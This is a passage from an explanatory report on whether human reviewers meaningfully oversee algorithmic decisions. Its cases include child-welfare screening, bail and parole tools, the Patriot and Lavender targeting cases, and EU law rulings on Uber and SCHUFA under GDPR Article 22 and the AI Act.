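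### Who narrowed the racial gap

The county also worried that the tool would treat Black families more harshly. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared what workers did with what would have happened if the score alone had decided. They had already published this comparison once, but they reran the full analysis after the county told them that their data contained faulty identifiers and sent new data.

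| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, first data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the score, first data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, county's new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score, county's new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The gap between races hardly changed in the new data, but the result on accuracy reversed. The score alone had been more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but in the new data it was less accurate, by 48.4 to 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. They add that accuracy here means predicting what the tool was built to predict, which workers do not see as their job.

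The comparison also has a weakness, because on the new data the score-alone rule would have led to investigations of more children of both races than workers investigated, and a change in volume can by itself widen the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations fixed. Selecting by score alone would then have meant investigating 66 per cent of calls involving Black children and 51 per cent of the rest, a gap of 15 points. Workers using the score investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points, so their judgement still narrowed the gap, but by 6 points rather than 11.

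The gap in workers' decisions was also 9 points before the tool arrived, which suggests that the score didn't change it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) disagree in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Using 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, from an initial 10.9. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among the highest-risk calls, where investigation is the default. They call the score-alone comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to run without people.

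Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract and still work with the county, as they disclose. The study's yearly figures show that the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, although the fall among high-risk calls lasted. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that an independent evaluation in 2019 found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes. The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is therefore weaker than the evidence that workers made more even decisions than they would have by following the score alone.

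The two claims are compatible anyway, because they answer different questions. Rittenhouse and colleagues study how decisions changed when workers were given the score. Stapleton and colleagues compare the workers' decisions with automatic approval of the score's recommendations, and a test of human influence needs that comparison, even if it is theoretical. The workers and the score may each have corrected some of the other's errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool, workers were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterwards the difference was 6 to 7 points. Reducing the workers' discretion may have helped narrow the gap.

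Neither comparison covers the design choices made before a call comes in. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, treats those choices as policy decisions. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which worked on the audit, objects that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on a family, with no recourse. A call worker can reject a score but cannot change what goes into it or move the cut-off of 18. The county still uses the tool, and Rittenhouse and colleagues name the third version as the latest.

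### Giving the score to a judge at random

Accidents are rarely random, so researchers prefer to randomly assign who sees a score when they can. Grimon and Mills did this with child-protection workers outside Allegheny County. They report in *Better Together?* (2025) that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though only about 4 per cent of the children in that system were Black.

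The best-known trial of this kind in a court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at the first hearing after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise or require cash bail. Imai and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation and a set of risk scores called the Public Safety Assessment, and in the rest the judge decided without them.

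Judging the decisions is hard, because nobody can observe how a person held to cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation solves much of this problem. Let p be the share of arrested people who would commit an offence or miss court if released on a signature. Let m be the share whom the judge releases and who then do so, and g the share whom the judge releases and who cause no trouble. The judge's mistakes are the bad releases plus the needless demands for bail:

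mistakes = m + (1 − p − g)

Researchers can count m and g but not p. They assigned cases at random, so p is the same on average with and without the score and cancels out when they subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. Random assignment therefore removes the kind of unknown that F was in the two-reviewer example.

The follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the score did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would have produced worse ones. The comparison with the score alone is less direct, because the trial had no group of cases decided that way. The choice between a signature and cash bail also doesn't determine whether someone goes free, since a person given cash bail may pay it and be released.

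This trial varied the score while the judge remained the decision-maker, so it measured the score's influence rather than the judge's. The result would be the same if the judge ignored the score, or if the score led the judge to improve many decisions and worsen as many others. In either case, the judge did not simply follow the recommendations, because applying them automatically would have led to different and, on this evidence, worse decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a wider review that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It is unclear whether Dane County still uses the assessment.

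### Two tools that staff seldom overruled

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2, 65 and 33 per cent of people were placed in the three profiles. Clerks could refuse the program's choice, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

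That rate could occur whether clerks caught every wrong profile or missed most of them. But according to the same report, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Both are reasons to think that many wrong profiles went through.

But a clerk could also affect the result without refusing it. The program relied partly on an interview with fixed answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who helped choose the answer could steer the profile before the computer calculated it, and this would not show up as an override. Poland used the program from 2014 to 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

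Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, when they consider temporary release or parole. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense* reports that in most cases people seem to accept its result by default. The full version requires an assessment of 43 items, so here too human judgement can enter before the score is calculated.

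Staff had errors to find. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an official report from 2014 that gave the tool a specificity of 57 per cent. On the usual definition, this means that 43 of every 100 prisoners who did not reoffend had received a medium or high risk score. But a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong, and it may have been impossible to tell from the files which prisoners these were. If staff rarely disagreed with the tool, that would be a failure only if they had information that should have changed their minds.

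Accepting the tool's score can also change outcomes. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If so, staff who defer to it may recommend releases they would otherwise have refused. Agreement rates also leave out prisoners without a current score. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. The tool was still in use in February 2025, and the Catalan government planned to update it that year.

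### Why the call workers' judgement counted

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for what they saw in Allegheny, but warn that historical data cannot separate their effects. They consider workers' access to independent information the most important. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, so they could still find a family's history when it was missing from the model's data. A worker who saw only the score would have had no other information to check it against.

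That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the heart-sound trial also had the recordings and still deferred to a machine with a high stated accuracy. Allegheny County presented the score as one consideration among several, and nobody expected workers to follow it every time. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports similar selectiveness in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, where staff disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

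Allegheny's workers could use the information because they had time to inspect the records and could investigate a low-scoring family on their own authority. Polish clerks had a formal right to refuse a profile, but they had little time to form a view and had reason to fear acting on it. This comparison of two quite different agencies proves little, though it agrees with what Sterz and colleagues would predict from their conditions for effective oversight.

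Many of the call workers had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators. Practice with the tool may not replace experience of working without it, since call workers almost never learn what happened to the families they screened. The data from 2016 and 2017 cannot show how later hires would do, because the tool was at most 17 months old when the data end.

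## Human approval of military targets

Call workers in Allegheny County had time to check a score against the county's own records. A person who approves a military target may see only what the machine displays and have a minute or less to act on it. The law of war requires the approver to judge whether the person or object is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The approver therefore needs evidence beyond the recommendation, time to weigh it and the authority to refuse.

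### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that uses radar to detect and classify objects in the sky and missiles to intercept them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist. He describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

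On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the air force's inquiry, reports that the battery's operators saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

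The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its operators reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The programmers had based the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile on missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, which made it so broad that an aircraft descending normally towards the airfield fitted it.

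The operators could still have changed the outcome, because the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had delayed firing. But they had little reason to delay, since the missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol and they had no other picture of the airspace to check it against. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their reliance on the system therefore came from this training and not just from automation bias. US investigators found no negligence, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports their conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

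This trust had also served the Army well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas protected by Patriot batteries. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If operators had spent longer on every alarm, they might have let a missile through.

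Real missiles were so rare that even a low error rate could have made alarms unreliable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. If the system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 4,500, about half its alarms would have been false. The same error rate would hardly matter in the heavy missile attack for which the Army had designed its largely automatic procedure. How much an operator should trust an alarm therefore depends on the number of friendly aircraft in the area as well as the quality of the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

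### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. Hawley explains that they wanted a "second look" before each engagement, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A system in automatic mode then could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

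On this account, the new gate worked mechanically, because nothing would have fired without the order. But the officer thought he was preparing for a decision he would make later.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays a different account, from US Central Command. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the other two more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. If this is right, people did decide to fire, but the three groups were not independent checks. Suppose each group alone would miss half of all false tracks. One false track in eight would get past all three if they judged independently, but half would if two of them accepted the third's verdict.

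The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, while a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true, since the command may not have followed the board's recommendation.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether waiting for permission would have been too slow, as Hawley thinks it often would be.

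### Lavender

Intelligence staff who compile targets in advance don't face the time limit of a Patriot crew reacting to something that seems about to hit it, so a very short review of those targets needs another explanation.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. According to Dawn's summary, they said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that the system marked as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but it received them from +972, so its article is not independent confirmation.

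According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had selected someone. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. They used the time to make sure the target was male, although the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. The same officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said that he handled dozens of targets a day and that an assessment of the likely harm to bystanders followed.

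Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of error, a woman marked by mistake. If the machine's errors were spread evenly among adults, the check would catch about half of them. But a system that looks for militants is more likely to wrongly mark men who resemble them in the data, such as a civilian who shares a militant's name or has bought his old phone. The check passes all of these men, so even an officer who applied it perfectly would catch only a small share of the machine's errors.

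The sources in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. They said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, superiors pressed them for more targets.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. In a reply to the Guardian, they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one.

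A fuller statement from the IDF (2024) sets out a procedure with three human roles. An intelligence analyst identifies the target after examining the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm in that case. Under this procedure, inclusion in Lavender cannot by itself justify treating a person as a target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law.

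Both sides say that a person approves each target, and they disagree mainly about what that person did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks what vetting followed the machine's initial screening. The length of Lavender's list matters little if analysts investigated each name from the beginning. But if the 20 seconds were the whole investigation, the three roles may have added little to the machine's identification of a person.

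The IDF's statements mostly describe what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. Both could be accurate if staff did not follow the rules. Neither IDF statement gives the time analysts spent on a target or the share of suggestions they rejected. Outsiders cannot determine these figures because, as Sylvia (2025) points out, the IDF has not given them access to the systems. The officers give a specific account of work they say they did, but it cannot establish how common the practice was or how long it lasted.

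An approver with plenty of time may still lack the information to disagree. According to an NZ Herald article, a former senior military official told reporters that intelligence reports to Israel's senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or an AI system, which made it hard to evaluate. The article also mentions an internal audit which found that some systems misunderstood Arabic slang. A commander who doesn't know that a translation came from a machine has no particular reason to question it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A person who checks only the tools' output would be unlikely to notice these flaws.

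Whoever sets the threshold for marking someone as a target may have more influence than any approver. Sylvia notes that a high threshold would reduce mistaken identifications if the system is accurate, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. The officer who approves one name at a time does not set that threshold, just as call workers in Allegheny did not set the cut-off for a mandatory investigation.

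### How many seconds a reviewer has

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the time for each target. Let N be the number of targets a day, R the number of people who share one stage of the review, and h the hours each of them spends on it. Then:

seconds per target = 3,600 × R × h ÷ N

Published figures give three rough values for N. Habsora, another Israeli system, suggests buildings and other objects as targets and can produce up to 100 a day, according to GRIP (2025). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day. By the Lieber Institute's reading of the +972 report, Lavender made at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, or about 880 a day. The number of reviewers is not public, so the table uses invented numbers and assumes each reviewer works eight hours a day.

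| Targets per day | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| 320 | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 880 | 33 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 880 targets a day, one person spending 20 seconds on each would have finished in under five hours, and 50 people sharing the work could have spent nearly half an hour on each. An officer who approved 60 a day at 20 seconds each would have needed only 20 minutes. If the officers' account is accurate, the number of targets did not by itself force such short reviews. The reviews were more likely short because of the demand for speed that the officers describe, or because the army decided not to require longer ones.

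The calculation leaves out reviewers' other duties, the uneven arrival of targets, and the fact that a person may stay in one place for only a few minutes. The figure of 37,000 may also be the length of the list at its peak, in which case the number of names added each day is unknown.

A deeper investigation would need far more people. According to GRIP, human analysts used to identify about 50 targets a year. At that pace, producing 100 a day would take 730 times the staff. Checking a proposed target should be quicker than finding one, so the true multiple is probably smaller. These figures suggest that a large military could spend half an hour checking each target, but could not research each one as thoroughly as analysts used to.

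Nobody can read a file of intercepted calls, compare it with other sources and look for a mistaken identity in 20 seconds, so an approval that short shows that these checks didn't all happen at that stage. Critics make the same argument about insurance denials issued in seconds. But people may have examined the target earlier, so the useful figure is the total time they spent on it across all stages. A short final approval also doesn't mean that the target was wrong, or that the reviewer was useless, since a reviewer can catch some errors at a glance.

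A longer review time proves even less. The Patriot operators had about a minute, compared with the officer's 20 seconds, but they could not have identified the aircraft as a Tornado by looking at the same symbol for the whole minute.

### What would count as human judgement

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix a level, and US officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. The same level of human involvement would hardly suit both a missile attack that lasts a minute and an air campaign planned over weeks.

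The directive's wording is about what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon could comply even if its operators approved everything without reading it. Hawley saw this problem with an older requirement for "positive human control", which he compares to the current policy. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and in his experience officials considered it met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The directive also concerns weapons, and it is debatable how far it covers software that only recommends targets.

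In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe command software that proposes kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. They expect the partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to bring the most advanced models into military tools.

In February 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic openly disputed how the department could use the company's models. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Neither Anthropic's condition nor the directive's wording clearly rules out a system in which an officer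 approves each name after 20 seconds, because a human is still involved.

Evidence of compliance would have to come from how approvers do their work. Logs could record how long an approver spent on a target and whether they opened the underlying intelligence. Exercises could measure how many false targets operators reject. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. An exercise that repeats familiar faults may therefore overstate how well a crew would handle a new one.

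Investigators could also re-examine a random sample of recommendations with full access to the intelligence and no time limit. Suppose they find that 100 of 1,000 were wrong, and that the approvers had rejected 50 of the 1,000, including 4 of the wrong ones. Rejecting 50 at random would have caught about 5 wrong targets, so the 5 per cent override rate would not be evidence of scrutiny. If the approvers had caught 45 wrong targets with the same number of rejections, their judgement would clearly have made a difference.

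The investigators in this audit would work from much the same intelligence as the approvers, so they could repeat its errors. After a strike, it may also be impossible to establish who was killed. Because the records are secret, only the military or people it gives access to them could carry out the audit.

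## Legal tests of whether a human reviewer's role is real

Outsiders cannot check how much work went into the target approvals in Gaza because the records are secret. Companies that dismiss drivers or refuse insurance claims also keep their records private, but a person who sues can ask a court to demand evidence. If the company produces too little, the court can rule against it without learning what the reviewers did.

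### A ban on decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

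The law therefore gives human review two roles. Review before a decision can keep that decision outside the ban, while review afterwards is a safeguard for decisions that may lawfully be fully automated.

A rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means can be avoided by paying someone to click "confirm". European regulators tried to close this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them as requiring that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority and competence resemble causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions for effective oversight. But a reviewer with both could still approve every decision without reading it, so a court also has to examine what the reviewer did.

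### Four Uber drivers and two reviewers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them.

*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out Uber's defence that software applying dozens of rules flagged possible fraud and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for facts that would confirm or rule out fraud. The law firm De Clercq adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

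The lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful. The appeal court wanted to know how the employees had influenced the decisions, but Uber did not explain. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which its Kraków team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and three of the drivers won.

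The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Nearly everything Uber offered in the other three cases described its procedure. That description would fit a team that confirmed every flag as well as one that investigated each of them. Uber could have helped its case by reporting how many flags the team had dismissed and why. Even a few files in which a driver's explanation had changed the result would have been evidence that the team influenced outcomes.

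The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees did enough, not that they had done nothing. This makes the burden of proof important. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law professor's site, include the question of whether the ruling partly reversed that burden. Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever makes a claim to prove it, whereas the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate its own compliance. When outsiders can't tell strong review from no review, the uncertainty counts against the company under the GDPR rule. That seems fair, since only the company has the records that could resolve it.

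The ruling gives companies another reason to claim that people review their decisions. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic to decisions made solely by automated means. A company that persuades a court its review is meaningful therefore escapes both the ban and this duty to explain, and the driver has less information to show that the review was not meaningful. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of the Austrian regulator, which has granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

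For the three drivers who won, the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the logic. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks such cases, records another ruling against Uber in October 2023, which led to €584,000 in penalty payments.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

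In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the conduct has stopped and that Uber has appealed.

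The dispute over permanent deactivations is about whether any person took part, which is easier to settle than whether a reviewer's work was meaningful. If an account closed seconds after a rating fell below a threshold and no employee appears in the log, a court has no reviewer's work to assess. The temporary blocks raise a question of timing, because a careful review the next day can prevent further losses but not the loss of the first day's income.

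A foundation called WIE International has brought a collective claim that would apply Article 22 to more of Uber's decisions. In a document published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation argues that Uber breaks the article's ban whenever its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride without human involvement. Few companies could have a person meaningfully review each of these decisions, so if the foundation wins, Uber would probably have to rely on an exception or change the system.

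### When the score is already the decision

A company can also produce a score and leave the final decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

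In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of responsibility. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

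The court reasoned that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected has not invoked it.

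The Amsterdam judges asked what the reviewers did. In SCHUFA, the court instead considered how closely the outcome follows the score, which is much easier to document. But close agreement does not prove that bank staff exercised no judgement, since officers who studied every file might refuse nearly the same applicants. Comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores would give better evidence. If the bank lends to those just above its cut-off and refuses those just below, the score probably determines the outcome.

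The judgment still protects applicants who cannot obtain that evidence. It may also apply beyond credit, since DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. It is less clear how far the reasoning covers employees who follow a score produced inside their own company, because the court was addressing a gap that arises when three parties are involved.

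### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR's test is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision. The EU's AI Act sets requirements earlier, when the system is designed. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk AI system, which the Act calls the provider, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. High-risk AI includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

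The provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. These measures must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
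- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has an extra rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Uber's procedure also involved two people, who both had to agree, but that requirement would not by itself stop one from relying on the other.

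Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the human is or how companies should comply. The Act does specify what kind of person is required, but it lets the deployer choose who that is and sets no minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

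These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and still applies.

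Article 14 mostly requires that overseers be able to do certain things, and an inspector can check much of this, including whether a stop button works. Awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect, and a training certificate is weak evidence that its holder resists the bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, mentions flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55 per cent among professional pilots who had the information needed to catch the error. It argues that a regulation can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should.

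### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the EU's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

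Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those advised by the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still affected those choices. Changing the system's design therefore reduced discrimination more than having a person check its advice.

Article 14 assumes that people who can override a system will do so when it threatens someone's rights. These participants could reject the advice, but they did not reject discriminatory advice more often than other advice. One explanation is that discrimination rarely shows in a single recommendation. If a system favours a man over an equally good woman, the overseer sees only a reasonable candidate, and the pattern appears when someone compares hundreds of cases. Motive may also matter, since participants said in later interviews that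 they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

The experiment's decisions did not affect real applicants for jobs or loans. Overseers with thorough training and clear instructions might do better, and the Act requires deployers to use competent, trained overseers. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on an ordinary professional who can override the system than against every arrangement Article 14 would allow.

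Gaube and colleagues suggest a division of labour that fits this finding. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, while others look at the system's behaviour over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. The others could notice a gap between men and women that nobody could see in a single file.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that legislators had been relying on an untested remedy. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by automation, as Article 22 does, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of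 them.

Green's more serious criticism is that such policies legitimise faulty systems. A government may answer objections that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by saying that an official will make the final decision, which makes the algorithm easier to adopt. If the official cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the public gets a faulty system and a false sense of security, and the official takes the blame for mistakes instead of those who bought or built the system.

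This makes people worse off if the government would have dropped the algorithm without the oversight requirement, because the requirement made the algorithm acceptable. If the government would have run it anyway with no human check, even a weak reviewer may have prevented some harm. Green's survey of policies does not measure how often each case occurs, so it supports treating the first as a serious risk but cannot show how common it is.

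The two European courts' rulings also count against a sweeping version of the charge. They found that Article 22 gave three drivers grounds to challenge their dismissal and that it covered SCHUFA's scoring. People are also sometimes capable of oversight. Call workers in Allegheny County, for example, recognised families whose risk scores were too low. But such successes depend on the setting, which strengthens Green's case for asking for evidence in each one.

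He proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and give empirical evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the system. The agency would have to make its case before anyone is harmed, whereas the Uber drivers could challenge the company only after losing their work. The process would take time and money, and an agency could choose a test that is easy to pass.

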